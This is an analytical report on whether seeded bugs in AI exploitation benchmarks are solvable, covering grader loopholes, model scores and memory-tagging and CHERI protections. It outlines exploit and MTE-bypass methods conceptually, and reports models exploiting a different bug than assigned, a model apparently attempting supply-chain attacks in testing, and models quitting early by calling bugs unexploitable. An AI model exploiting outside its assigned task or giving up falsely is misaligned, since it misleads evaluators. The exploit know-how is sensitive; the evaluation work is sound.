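Because ExploitBench grades 16 steps separately, it gives some information about bugs that models don't fully exploit. If a model demonstrates a primitive, such as writing to an address of its choice outside the sandbox, then a challenge that asks only for that primitive is solvable. The write also shows that the bug gives an attacker more than a crash.

Getting past the sandbox doesn't show that the remaining steps are possible. Lee and Brumley count a bug as past the sandbox if the model achieved any of five steps, including finding where the main program sits in memory, which is much less than being able to change memory. The evaluator would have to know which steps Mythos Preview reached on the three bugs where it got past the sandbox without running code.

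A model's failure to earn credit on a challenge doesn't prove that the challenge is impossible. Bugs in V8's optimising compiler, for example, rarely cause a crash, because the compiler produces incorrect code without an immediate memory error. A model can therefore get no credit for the crash step even though the bug is exploitable.

The grader also credits a primitive or code execution only if the submission works in three rounds with different memory layouts. This rule suits V8, where Lee and Brumley want reliable exploits, but would be far too strict for some exploits on a target with memory tagging. An exploit that has one chance per round to guess a 4-bit tag would work in one round out of 16 on average, but it would pass all three rounds only once in 4,096 tries and so almost never earn credit.

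A model can also get credit for exploiting the wrong bug. The grader compares the vulnerable and fixed builds to confirm that a submission triggers the seeded bug, but it tests for primitives and code execution on the vulnerable build. Because credit accumulates across submissions, a model could trigger the seeded bug with one and run code through a different bug with another. Running the final exploit on the fixed build would expose this.

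### Solves since May 2026

Scores on both tests have risen quickly, but they measure different things. An ExploitGym score is the share of challenges solved. According to Epoch AI, the ExploitBench leaderboard shows the average share of the 16 steps that a model reaches, so a score of 75% does not mean that the model ran code on three quarters of the bugs.

Some of the figures from May to September come from secondary sources. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* relays OpenAI's results for two models in June, and Penligent, a security company, relays one from July.

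| Date (2026) | Test | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | ExploitGym | All models and runs | 239 of 898 (26.6%) | Wang and colleagues |
| May | ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, both sets of runs | Code execution on 21 of 41 bugs | Cheng and colleagues |
| June | ExploitGym | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | Machine Heart |
| June | ExploitGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Machine Heart |
| July | ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol, longer run | 33.7% | Penligent |
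| September | ExploitGym | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI |
| September | ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| September | ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | OpenAI |
| September | Bugs from June to August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% | OpenAI |

The ExploitGym scores are not all comparable. GPT-5.5 solved 13.4% of the challenges in May and 25.95% in June, which suggests that OpenAI changed the time limit or some other condition. If GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% refers to all 898 challenges, it solved about 381, including at least 142 that no model had solved in May. But the percentage doesn't show which challenges were solved, so other evaluators can't use it to reclassify any unverified challenge as solvable. They would need a list of the solved challenges and, ideally, the exploits.

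The 100% score on ExploitBench implies code execution on all 41 bugs, including the 20 that Mythos Preview had not finished in May. Each bug has at most 16 steps, so a single missing step would have lowered the score to 99.8% or less. The score pools five attempts per bug, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

OpenAI worries that exposure to old bugs in training inflated the result. This hardly matters for solvability, because a remembered exploit shows that a challenge can be solved just as well as a new one does. The larger problem is that an exploit may not use the assigned bug. Socket reports that in one task GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and recalled a different known one. In the test on newer bugs, it found and used two that nobody had known about. Until someone runs the exploits on the fixed builds,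 the perfect score is strong but incomplete evidence that all 41 seeded bugs are exploitable. Lee and Brumley's conclusion went further than their evidence in May, but it now looks largely correct.

Counting solves worked here because exploits existed and models eventually found them. It may not work on targets with stronger protection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra ran code in hardened browsers during expert-led tests without production safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

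Neither benchmark uses memory tagging or CHERI. Their defences mostly hide addresses, or detect or confine the damage after a bad access, so solving a challenge there doesn't show that the same bug can be exploited on a tagged or CHERI build. If every model scores zero on the protected version, an evaluator who only counts solves can't tell whether that version can be solved.

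## The case for reasoning from the protection, and how such verdicts have fared

An evaluator in that position can still study the bug and the protection and work out whether any attack is left. Of the three approaches, only this one can show that a challenge is impossible. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, calls an exploit a "constructive proof of vulnerability", and the other two approaches, a reference exploit and a model's solve, both provide that kind of proof.

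An argument for impossibility does not have to list every attack. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) relies on the fact that an attack on memory can work only if the bad access goes undetected. If the protection stops every bad access the bug can cause, the attacker's planned next steps don't matter. This is why synchronous memory tagging, with different tags on neighbouring blocks, made the invented server's challenge impossible. An attacker can crash the server but can't change the account record.

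The same reasoning often applies to other programs. *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) describes the analysis of a defence as work done once for a large class of programs, whereas ordinary verification has to show that each program is free of memory errors. However, the result holds only against certain attackers and leaves open whether others could succeed.

Analysis can also show that a challenge is solvable, as it did for the tagged server that keeps the name and the account record in one block. But an evaluator who has worked this out can write the attack and run it, which would also expose a broken server or grader.

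### What a proof has to show

Dullien's proofs need a stricter definition of a weird state, because even a correct program briefly passes through steps that match no state in its design. Dullien does not count these steps as weird states, since they lead to the intended next state whatever the attacker does.

A program can enter a weird state without a security failure, so Dullien defines failure separately, as a game. The toy password program returns a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. In the game, the attacker sends some messages, another user stores a random password and secret, and the attacker sends more messages. The program is secure if the attacker's chance of getting the secret is no better than it would be from guessing one 32-bit password per message. With a million messages, for instance, that chance should be about 1 in 4,300.

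The proof also needs an attacker model, which states what the bug lets the attacker do. Real bugs usually corrupt memory only at a particular point in the program, so Dullien's attacker, who can flip bits at any moment, is unrealistically strong. A program that withstands this attacker also withstands weaker ones.

The linked-list version of the program stores the address of the next entry beside each password and secret. One flipped bit can move that address along by one cell, so the program reads an entry from the wrong starting point and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When it deletes the misread entry, it overwrites the other user's password with a list address that the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that address as the password to collect the other user's secret. The program's instructions run in their normal order, so a protection that only guards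 this order would not have stopped the attack.

The array version holds only passwords and secrets, in fixed slots, and has no addresses to corrupt. Dullien lists only five effects that a flipped bit can have on it. Ruling out all five is stronger than a list of failed attacks, because it covers attacks nobody has thought of.

The result no longer holds if the rules change slightly so that other users also collect their secrets. When a user collects a secret, the published array program sets the stored password to zero but leaves the secret in its slot until it reuses the slot. An attacker who flips one bit of that zero knows the new password and can use it to collect the old secret. This does no harm in Dullien's game, where the other user never collects a secret and the attacker already knows any secrets left in emptied slots. None of the five listed effects covers this case, and Dullien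 leaves it to readers to check the list against the code. An evaluator who relied on the phrase "provably unexploitable" and used the program on a server whose users do collect their secrets would have a solvable challenge.

### Why the proofs have stayed small

The array program is 45 lines long in a simplified assembly language, while Lee and Brumley put engines like V8 at several million lines. Extending the proof to such a target would first require a complete specification of what the target is meant to do, which most software lacks. The proof would then have to cover every weird state the bug can produce, and Dullien points out that many bugs can produce a large number of them. On the theoretical side, *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* argues that constructing an exploit should be as hard as checking a program's safety properties. No known method for that problem is fast on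 all programs, and in general it has no complete solution.

Later work has refined the theory or studied only small programs and simplified models. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) defines an exploit as behaviour of a compiled program that no surrounding code could have produced in the source language. It applies the definition to models of several known attacks, including code-reuse and timing attacks.

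Research on embedded devices comes closest to Dullien's bit-flipping attacker, because attackers can disturb the hardware of these devices. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) defines the attacker's goal as violating a condition written into the program, and limits the number of faults per run. *A tool assisted methodology to harden programs against multi-faults injections* (2023) uses a tool to find attacks that need up to a chosen number of faults, then protects one point in each attack so that it needs more faults. The resulting proof covers the attacks the tool found, under the types of fault considered.

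For larger software, even a verified compiler does not settle whether an attack can succeed. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) adds security countermeasures to CompCert and proves that they do not disturb legal executions, but does not prove that they have any effect on an attack. Proving that would probably require adding an attacker model to the formal definition of how programs run. Informal arguments are still normal even for the easier task of showing that an attacker can compute something with a weird machine. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) calls its theorems proof sketches and describes this as standard practice.

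### Bugs designed to be harmless

An evaluator who plants a bug can control what it does, which makes it easier to argue that an exploit is impossible. In *Chaff Bugs*, Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) used this control for defence. They added thousands of overflows to the web server nginx and two other real programs. The bugs were meant to look exploitable but be harmless, so that attackers would waste time on them.

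The danger of an overflow depends on what it overwrites and with what value. Some of the planted bugs overwrite only a dummy variable that the program never uses. Others overwrite something sensitive, such as a return address, but code scattered through the program has already forced the value being written to zero, so the worst outcome is a crash. The method therefore suits only programs that can tolerate crashes, such as a server that restarts failed processes.

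Even with this much control, Hu and colleagues had to rule out overflows into unused dummy blocks on the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. They couldn't guarantee that a dummy block would sit directly after the overflowing one, so the overflow might have hit something important instead. They did allow heap overflows that damage the allocator's own records, after analyzing the code of one allocator version and concluding that it would always detect the damage and stop. That conclusion depends on a check that a patch had added to this version, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a case. They also warn that later changes to a program's source could make a harmless bug exploitable.

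A popular tool that sorts crashes by how exploitable they look wrongly rated all 2,864 of the bugs in the test "exploitable" or "probably exploitable". Hu and colleagues note that such tools tend to err in this direction so as not to miss real bugs. The result doesn't show whether human experts would have made the same mistake. But an evaluator who chose challenges by this tool's ratings could fill a benchmark with bugs that nobody can exploit.

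### What experts have dismissed

Most verdicts on real targets are informal. *Antiproof* (2026) explains that a crash detector can prove that a memory bug exists, but an expert still has to judge whether an attacker could use it. The test may have run with privileges an attacker lacks, a mitigation may block the attack, or the bug may reveal only one byte.

These judgements have been wrong in some famous cases. Dullien cites bugs in the mail server Sendmail, a copy with a "negative" length in the web server Apache, and Rowhammer, a hardware fault that flips bits in memory chips. Large parts of the security and computer science communities were convinced that the corruption could not be exploited, until working exploits appeared. Dullien co-wrote the one that used Rowhammer to gain control of the kernel.

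A recent example is CVE-2023-6702, a V8 bug that Mythos Preview exploited with a plan that experts had dismissed as too complex. The experts were Seunghyun Lee, who built ExploitBench with Brumley, and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the bug. Cheng and colleagues report that the publicly known exploits were probabilistic.

They had rejected only one route, and one of them had already exploited the bug. But this distinction may not matter if the success condition requires reliability. Under Lee and Brumley's three-round rule, an exploit that works half the time would have only a one-in-eight chance of passing. If the rejected route is the only reliable one, wrongly ruling it out means wrongly judging the challenge unsolvable.

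Lee and Brumley mention other bugs from which Mythos Preview gained far more than experienced researchers had expected. These examples don't give an error rate, because overturned dismissals usually attract more attention than correct ones. The V8 case does suggest that such verdicts can go out of date. The two experts were judging how hard the plan would be to carry out, and models can make that work easier.

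### What models have dismissed

A harmless test result can also lead to a wrong verdict. In Wang and colleagues' V8 case, the example produced a harmless error message, and anyone who stopped there would have dismissed a bug that GPT-5.4 went on to exploit. The model found that the fault depended on the kind of object involved, not the particular value in the example, and this led it to an input that did corrupt the program's behaviour. The bug was first reported after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have remembered a solution. The exploit failed with defences on, but this doesn't show that every exploit of the bug would fail.

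Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged a bug unexploitable and stopped early. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed for each challenge and solved 7, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 used 67 minutes and solved 15. Evaluators could measure how reliable these verdicts are by checking how often one model exploited a bug that another had declared unexploitable.

Whether a model gives up also depends on its instructions. Lee and Brumley told models not to give up in their main prompt, and added extra messages in a second set of runs. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, so at least nine of the bugs it had failed on could yield one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, but its runs also had about three times as many connection failures.

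Agreement among several models may add little support to a verdict, because the models are likely to share blind spots. In Wang and colleagues' two-hour runs, five models from four companies all failed on 129 bugs that Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 exploited. The five models saw the same descriptions and triggers, had the same time limit and probably learned from many of the same public write-ups.

Shared blind spots make a unanimous verdict of "impossible" much less reliable. Suppose that 100 challenges are solvable and 100 are impossible. Each of five models correctly labels all the impossible ones but also labels 60 of the solvable ones impossible. If their errors were independent, all five would wrongly agree on about 8 solvable challenges, and a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 7% of the time. If instead 40 of the solvable challenges need a trick that none of the models can find, all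 five will be wrong about those 40, and a unanimous verdict will be wrong about 29% of the time. Adding more models with the same blind spot would not correct those 40 errors.

### When no exploit is known

The same problem affects records of real-world exploits. Suciu and colleagues' *Expected Exploitability* (2021) tries to predict which known vulnerabilities will get a working exploit. A predictor needs past examples of both outcomes. A published exploit is strong evidence that a bug is exploitable, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it isn't, because someone may write an exploit later or may already have a secret one.

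Therefore, few bugs labelled "exploitable" are mislabelled, but an unknown number of those labelled "not exploitable" can be exploited. *Expected Exploitability* calls this class-dependent noise and aims for predictions that stay accurate despite it. A predictor trained on these labels without allowing for the noise could underrate bugs whose exploits are still missing or secret.

Evaluators create the same bad labels if they mark every unsolved challenge as impossible. A more accurate label is "no known exploit", with a date and the exact configuration. Predictions can help evaluators decide which of these challenges an expert should study first. But a prediction that nobody will write an exploit may only reflect a lack of interest in the bug, so it can't show that no exploit exists.

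### How much weight a verdict can bear

A proof under a stated attacker model deserves the most weight, provided the model matches the challenge. The evaluator has to compare the two on what the bug lets the attacker change, what else the attacker and other users can do, and what counts as success. Dullien's array program shows that one extra action by an ordinary user can create a mismatch.

For most protected targets, it is more realistic to argue structurally that exploiting this class of bug requires a certain bad access, which the protection always stops. The argument works best for the kind of mitigation Dullien recommends, which detects corruption and ends the program regardless of the attacker's plan. A mitigation that blocks only one known technique can't support the argument, because another technique may achieve the same result.

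The evaluator should write down every condition a structural argument depends on. For the tagged server, tagging must be synchronous, neighbouring blocks must never share a tag, the faulty copy must be the bug's only effect, and a crash must not count as success. Repeated runs of the trigger can test whether the processor stops the copy, but someone has to read the allocator's code to confirm that neighbouring tags always differ. If the tags are random, the argument yields only a probability. A 4-bit tag falls well short of the definition of an effective defence in the 2017 work on probabilistic defences, which requires that an attacker have only a negligible chance of telling the defence apart from a perfect one.

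One expert's opinion is enough to decide which challenges to examine first, but not to declare a challenge impossible. It is more useful if the expert gives a reason that others can check. A colleague can search the code for an exception to "the attacker can't control the value that the overflow writes", but can't do the same for "too complex". A model's opinion deserves no more weight than an expert's, even if several models agree. A challenge that has been judged only by opinion should stay in the unverified group.

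## Which seeded bugs stay exploitable under memory tagging

Whether the tagged server's bug is unexploitable depends on several conditions, such as synchronous tag checking and different tags on neighbouring blocks. Real targets differ on all of these conditions, sometimes between two programs on the same phone. An evaluator can therefore tell very little from the fact that a target "has MTE" and has to check each condition for the exact build.

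### What the tag check catches

Each thread of a program can use its own mode, according to *MTE As Implemented, Part 1* (Brand, 2023), which reports tests by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In asynchronous mode, the program keeps running with corrupted memory until the operating system's kernel checks the flag that records the mismatch.

The bug is exploitable in asynchronous mode if the attacker can finish the attack before the kernel detects the flag and stops the server. On the invented server, a single write makes a user an administrator, but the attacker must then request the secret file. The server receives that request through the kernel, which may detect the flag first. The evaluator would have to run the attack to find out.

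The allocator's rule for choosing tags matters just as much. *Enable MTE on Pixel 8* (kees, 2023) calls tagging a powerful defence against linear buffer overflows, which write continuously from one block into the next. But a program that uses a wrong index can skip the next block and write further away. Suppose an allocator alternates between two separate sets of eight tags. Neighbouring blocks then never share a tag, so no linear overflow gets through. A write that skips one block lands on a block whose tag comes from the same set of eight, so it passes one time in eight. It would pass only one time in 16 if the allocator chose each tag at random from all 16.

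Some memory may be untagged. According to the Android Open Source Project's developer guide, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) implementation*, the allocator tags the heap, but the compiler must add tagging for the stack, which holds a function's local variables. If the evaluator plants a stack overflow in a program compiled without stack tagging, tag checks won't catch it, even on a phone where heap tagging works.

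Tagging may also be off. On the Pixel 8, the user has to enable it in the developer settings. According to kees, that menu turns it on for ordinary programs, so an evaluator who plants a bug in the kernel should confirm separately that the kernel uses tagging too.

An attacker who learns the tags no longer has to guess. Brand calls such attacks "known-tag-bypasses" and considers the secrecy of tag values key to the protection. Secrecy matters less when the attacker can't act on the knowledge. On the tagged server, the faulty copy always uses a pointer with the name block's tag, and the next block always has a different tag, so knowing both wouldn't help an attacker who can't change either. With a use-after-free, the attacker may be able to wait until the reused block has the same tag as the old pointer, and leaked tags would show when the two match.

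Finally, some bugs never cause a tag mismatch. The simplest is an overflow from one field into another within the same block of memory. Another occurs when a program allocates a block without clearing it and later sends the whole block to a user, including data left from its previous use. The tags match because the program is reading its own live block through a valid pointer. A challenge that requires only such a leak is therefore as solvable with memory tagging as without it.

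### The odds of a lucky tag

When an exploit depends on chance, the grader's rules can decide whether a challenge is solvable. The table's values are calculated assuming, for simplicity, that there are 16 equally likely tags, that every run gets fresh tags, and that the exploit always works when the tags match.

| What the grader requires | Chance of passing with blind guesses |
|---|---|
| One success in one attempt | 1 in 16 (6.25%) |
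| At least one success in ten independent restarts | about 48% |
| Three successes in three runs | 1 in 4,096 |
| At least nine successes in ten runs | about 1 in 7 billion |

A bug can therefore be exploitable on a server that restarts after every crash but practically impossible to exploit under a strict grader. With unlimited submissions, however, the model can eventually pass the strict grader too. After 2,839 submissions, the chance of having passed the three-run test at least once reaches 50%. At one submission a minute, that takes about 47 hours, so whether the challenge can be solved depends partly on the limit on time or submissions.

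The odds fall quickly if the exploit needs more than one lucky tag match. With two bad accesses to separately tagged blocks, one attempt in 256 works, and ten restarts give about a 4% chance of success.

A restarted process can keep the same tags, because some servers handle each connection in a copy of one parent process, and each copy inherits the parent's memory and tags. If the bug lets the attacker choose the tag in a pointer, they need at most 16 guesses to find the right one. Otherwise, the exploit either works on every copy or fails on every copy until the parent restarts. An evaluator who tests only one parent process could therefore easily mistake an unlucky set of tags for an impossible challenge.

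In an ordinary program, a wrong guess usually crashes one process, but in the kernel it can bring down the whole machine. If the rules end the attempt at the first crash, the attacker gets one guess, with a 6.25% chance of being right.

### Attacks on tagged phones

Brand's tests show how the hardware behaves but include no exploit that an evaluator could use as a reference. Project Zero ran them on pre-production hardware between mid-2022 and early 2023 to learn whether MTE could support real security protections or was useful only for finding bugs. The team tagged memory by hand in small standalone programs. The published test code could help an evaluator confirm that a forbidden access causes a fault, but not that a seeded bug in a browser or kernel can be exploited.

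Brand also assessed how effective MTE-based protections would be in several products, and calls this assessment subjective. Brand favours MTE overall and urges makers of products with large amounts of C and C++ code to push for MTE support. An evaluator can cite this work as a reason to check for tag leaks and asynchronous mode, but it does not settle whether a particular challenge can be solved.

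*TikTag* (2024) demonstrates two code patterns that leak the tag of any chosen memory address through speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by guessing what the program will do next and running ahead. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but measurable traces can remain. The researchers used the patterns against Chrome and the Linux kernel. Their tests on a Pixel 8 recovered a tag with more than 95% success in under four seconds, according to *Researchers Warn of Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) Bypass*.

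Such a leak can greatly improve the odds in the table. If it gives the right tag 95% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, the exploit passes the three-run test about 86% of the time instead of once in 4,096 tries.

*TikTag* supplies only one part of an exploit. The attacker also needs a memory bug and a way to run or trigger one of the leaking code patterns from the challenge's starting position. Someone who can only send names to the invented server may be unable to run or trigger one. The paper also proposes defences, including speculation barriers in the Linux kernel, and a target that uses them may not leak. An evaluator could build a reference exploit from this leak and the seeded bug, but would have to run it on the exact target.

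GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* (2024) describes a complete exploit for a bug in the software for Arm's Mali graphics processor. A malicious Android app could use the bug to run code in the kernel and take full control of the phone, even with MTE on. The exploit avoids the tags instead of guessing them. LWN's *Man Yue Mo* (2024), named after the researcher, quotes the explanation that the graphics processor accesses physical memory directly, which bypasses MTE.

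The exploit would be a good candidate for a reference if the challenge used this same bug on a Pixel 8 with the old graphics driver and started the attacker from an installed app. The evaluator would still have to rerun it and test it on a patched control. It would not show that an ordinary kernel overflow on the same phone is exploitable, because that overflow goes through the main processor, which checks tags.

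The researcher later found a second bug in the same driver. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* reports an exploit for it, tested on a Pixel 8 with kernel tagging on. The researcher reasonably expects the exploit to work on the Pixel 7 and 9 with minor changes, but a Pixel 9 challenge would remain unverified until someone made those changes and ran the exploit on a Pixel 9.

Attacks can also start from processors other than the GPU. In their 2025 conference talk *AI Accelerated Exploiting*, Pan and Jheng presented an attack on an MTE-enabled Pixel that starts from its DSP, a separate processor for tasks such as audio. They divide Android exploits into universal ones and ones that work only for a certain chipset, vendor or phone model. A reference exploit may therefore stop working when an evaluator moves the challenge to another phone, even if both phones use tagging.

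Pan and Jheng list about ten defences in the Android kernel besides MTE, and any of them could be why an exploit fails on a tagged phone. To check whether tagging is the cause, the evaluator can rerun the exploit with tagging switched off and the other defences left on. If the exploit then works, tagging was blocking it, but if it still fails, the evaluator has learned nothing about tagging.

### Apple's tests and Calif's exploit

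Apple designed Memory Integrity Enforcement to close several of these gaps. It combines synchronous tagging with typed allocators, which keep different kinds of data apart, and measures that keep tags secret. After five years of design work, Apple's attack team tried to adapt earlier iPhone exploit chains and could not rebuild any of them. Calif, a security company, relays a broader claim from Apple's research that the protection disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including the leaked exploit kits Coruna and Darksword.

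This is good evidence that attackers can no longer reuse their old work, but weaker evidence about any single seeded bug. A chain uses several bugs and fails as soon as one step fails, so some of its other bugs may still be exploitable. A challenge may also require much less than control of a phone. Finally, the people who built those chains chose their bugs before the protection existed, and an attacker who knows about it would look for different ones.

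In May 2026, Calif announced what it believed to be the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with Memory Integrity Enforcement. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, and Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later. Josh Maine built the tooling, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

The exploit starts from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1, uses only normal system calls and ends with a root shell. Calif ran it directly on an M5 Mac with the kernel's protection on. The exploit is "data-only": it changes the kernel's data but never redirects the kernel to code the attacker chooses.

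Anthropic had given Calif access to Mythos Preview in April, TechRadar reports. The model helped find the bugs and develop the exploit throughout. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belong to known classes, but that getting past a new protection without human help "can be tricky". Since experts and the model worked together, the case establishes that someone can exploit this target, but not that Mythos Preview could have done so alone.

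It also doesn't show that an arbitrary seeded bug is exploitable. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published on 27 July, describes the two bugs. One reveals leftover kernel memory, and the other makes the kernel treat one kind of object as another. Neither is a buffer overflow or a use-after-free, the two kinds of bug that memory tagging is mainly meant to stop. Calif calls the pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful" for this purpose.

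Attackers can search until they find a bug they can exploit despite the protection, while an evaluator chooses the bug first and then asks whether an exploit exists. Suppose that only one kernel bug in 50 is still exploitable under the protection. A team that finds 100 bugs has an 87% chance of finding at least one exploitable bug, but a seeded bug picked at random has a 2% chance of being exploitable. Calif could therefore have succeeded even if most seeded bugs on the same Mac were impossible to exploit.

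A challenge built from only one of Calif's two bugs would still be unverified, because the exploit uses both. Both bugs occur when the Mac connects to a malicious file server, so a model could not reach them if the test environment blocked all such connections.

### Building a challenge from Calif's bugs

Calif invited people and AI systems to exploit the pair on a fully protected Mac, making this one of the few public challenges on a target with memory tagging. Calif calls the task "deliberately artificial" because there may be easier ways to gain control of a Mac. In *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, Sims describes how researchers at Bynario used one such route, a flaw in Screen Sharing that let them run commands as root. They didn't corrupt memory, so Memory Integrity Enforcement had nothing to detect. A grader that checks only for root access would count that as a solution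 to Calif's challenge.

A patched control would catch this, but only if the evaluator picks the right version of macOS. Apple fixed one bug credited to Calif in macOS 26.5, but ironPeak points out that the exploit did not use it. Calif dates the fixes for the two relevant bugs to macOS 26.6, so a genuine exploit would still work on 26.5, and an evaluator using that version as the control would wrongly reject it. On 26.6, an exploit of an unrelated bug could also stop working and appear genuine, because Apple's late-July updates addressed nearly 200 issues across its products, according to Sims.

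Official descriptions are a poor guide to whether a bug is exploitable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64704* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the more dangerous of the two bugs as one that may let an app cause "unexpected system termination". An evaluator who read only this entry would expect a crash, but Calif had already used the bug to take over a Mac.

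Outsiders cannot yet check the exploit. Calif first promised to publish a 55-page technical report after Apple shipped fixes. In July it planned to present the exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and publish the report afterwards. Calif lists ten write-ups on Apple systems, the newest from 30 September, but not this report. Apple's fixes support Calif's account of the bugs but do not confirm the exploit. Calif does not state in either of its two posts how often the exploit works, so it is unclear whether it would pass a strict grader. Until Calif publishes the report or shares the code, other evaluators have a credible claim that the pair is exploitable but no reference exploit they can run.

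### Emulators, virtual machines and real chips

Where an exploit runs can matter as much as the bug. Physical phones and Macs are awkward in a large evaluation because they cost money and someone has to reset them after every crash. A *virtual machine* is cheaper. It runs a complete operating system on the host's processor but replaces devices such as the screen and disk with software versions. An *emulator* also imitates the processor in software, so a tagged Arm system can run on a computer without tagging hardware.

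One attempt at Calif's challenge shows that the environment may matter a lot. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) presents an AI agent's account of the attempt. The agent, running on the open-weight model Kimi K3, worked for 43 hours in a virtual machine on an M5 Max Mac, with a kernel variant made for virtual machines. It reports that it triggered both bugs and could write to kernel memory and read small parts of it, but did not become root.

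The agent blames the virtual machine, which did so little that the leftover memory leaked by the first bug was almost always empty. To continue, the agent needed that memory to contain useful addresses, and it expected a busy physical Mac to have plenty of them. If this is right, the same bugs could be far harder to exploit in the virtual machine than on the Mac it runs on, and a reference exploit from one would not show that a challenge on the other can be solved.

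Suiche's experiment is a useful warning about virtual machines, but it can't count as a test of memory tagging. The description of the setup lists four enabled protections, and tagging isn't one of them. The evidence is also thin, because the agent wrote its own account and the explanation still needs to be tested on a physical Mac.

Emulators can differ from real chips in more basic ways. Most do not reproduce speculative execution, so *TikTag*'s leak would probably fail in an emulator even if it worked on the phone it imitates. GitHub's bugs would also be unreachable on an emulated phone without a Mali graphics processor. Either difference could make a challenge that is solvable on the phone impossible in the emulator, and every model would fail it.

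An emulator can also make a bug look more exploitable than it is on real hardware. If the emulator starts its random number generator from the same value each time, it will assign the same tags in every run. An exploit that relies on one lucky match could then pass three runs out of three in the emulator but almost never do so on a phone. An emulator might also miss a tag check that the real chip performs, or report an asynchronous error later than the chip would.

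The reference exploit therefore has to run on the same target the model is given, whether an emulator or a real Pixel, because success on one doesn't show that the challenge can be solved on the other. An evaluator who tests models in an emulator but wants to draw conclusions about phones needs to run the exploit on both. If it works only in the emulator, the challenge can be solved there, but a model's score is not evidence of what that model could do to a phone.

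## Which seeded bugs stay exploitable on CHERI

Unlike memory tagging, CHERI has no secret for an attacker to guess, so repeating an access that the processor blocked will not make it succeed. Whether a seeded bug stays exploitable therefore depends mostly on the kind of bug and on how the evaluator built the software.

| Seeded bug | Does CHERI stop it in a fully converted program? |
|---|---|
| Overflow past an object | Yes, if the allocator sets correct bounds |
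| Overflow within an object | Only with an extra compiler setting, though overwritten pointers become unusable without it |
| Use-after-free on the heap | Only with added software, and not always at once |
| Use of a local variable after its function has returned | Not on standard CheriBSD, but a 2026 research prototype does |
| Reading uninitialised memory | Only with settings that clear the memory first |
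| Type confusion | Only if the program mistakes plain data for a pointer |
| Logic error | No |

### Fully converted programs and mixed ones

The table covers pure-capability programs, in which every pointer is a CHERI capability. In a hybrid program, only the pointers the programmer has marked are capabilities, and the rest are ordinary addresses. An ordinary pointer has no bounds of its own, so an overflow through one may be as exploitable as on a normal processor.

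CheriBSD runs ordinary and fully converted programs side by side, so an evaluator can easily confuse them. If someone compiled the target with the wrong option, a model would face an unprotected program on a CHERI machine. A quick check is to print the size of a pointer, which is 16 bytes in a fully converted program and 8 in an ordinary one. The first program in *Adversarial CHERI Exercises and Missions* (Watson, Davis and colleagues), a set of training tasks from the University of Cambridge and its partners, does this. The kernel needs a separate check, because converting an application does not convert the kernel.

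### Overflows

CHERI stops an overflow past an object, such as the invented server's faulty copy, only if the allocator gives each block its own bounds. One of the Cambridge exercises contains a small allocator that divides one large array into blocks without narrowing the bounds. An overflow from one block corrupts the allocator's records in the next, and the program crashes only later, when it uses those records. After the student adds the missing bounds, the processor stops the overflow immediately. Many large programs have their own allocators, so an evaluator should check whether the target's allocator has the same fault.

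An overflow can also go uncaught in a large block, because the block's bounds may extend past its end. A CHERI capability stores its bounds in compressed form, which cannot express every length exactly. The allocator has to add padding to keep other objects out of the extra space. In the Cambridge team's overflow mission, a function pointer sits just after a 25,000-byte buffer. Without padding, the buffer's bounds also cover the function pointer, and an overflow can overwrite it.

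Even then, the attacker's bytes are plain data, so writing them over the pointer clears its validity bit, and the program faults when it tries to use the pointer. If an administrator flag sat there instead, the overflow could change it, because a flag has no validity bit. The same allocator bug could therefore make one challenge solvable and leave another impossible.

Overflows within an object work in a similar way. A pointer to one field can reach the rest of the object unless the evaluator turns on a compiler setting called sub-object bounds. CTSRD-CHERI's *Corrupt a control-flow pointer using a subobject buffer overflow* leaves this setting off and lets an array overflow into a function pointer in the same record. CHERI again prevents the program from using the damaged pointer, but it would not protect a neighbouring number. If the invented server kept the name and the account record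 in one object, the attack on its check number would work on CHERI as it does with memory tagging. With sub-object bounds on, the copy would stop at the end of the name.

A talk at BSDCan (2026) reports a planted bug of this kind from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest in which AI systems find and repair bugs. The speakers found that an attacker could exploit an overflow within an object using input that AddressSanitizer, a common memory-error detector, would not report. An evaluator who relied on that tool to judge the bug could miss the exploit.

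### Use-after-free

CHERI needs added software or hardware to protect against use-after-free. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of both.

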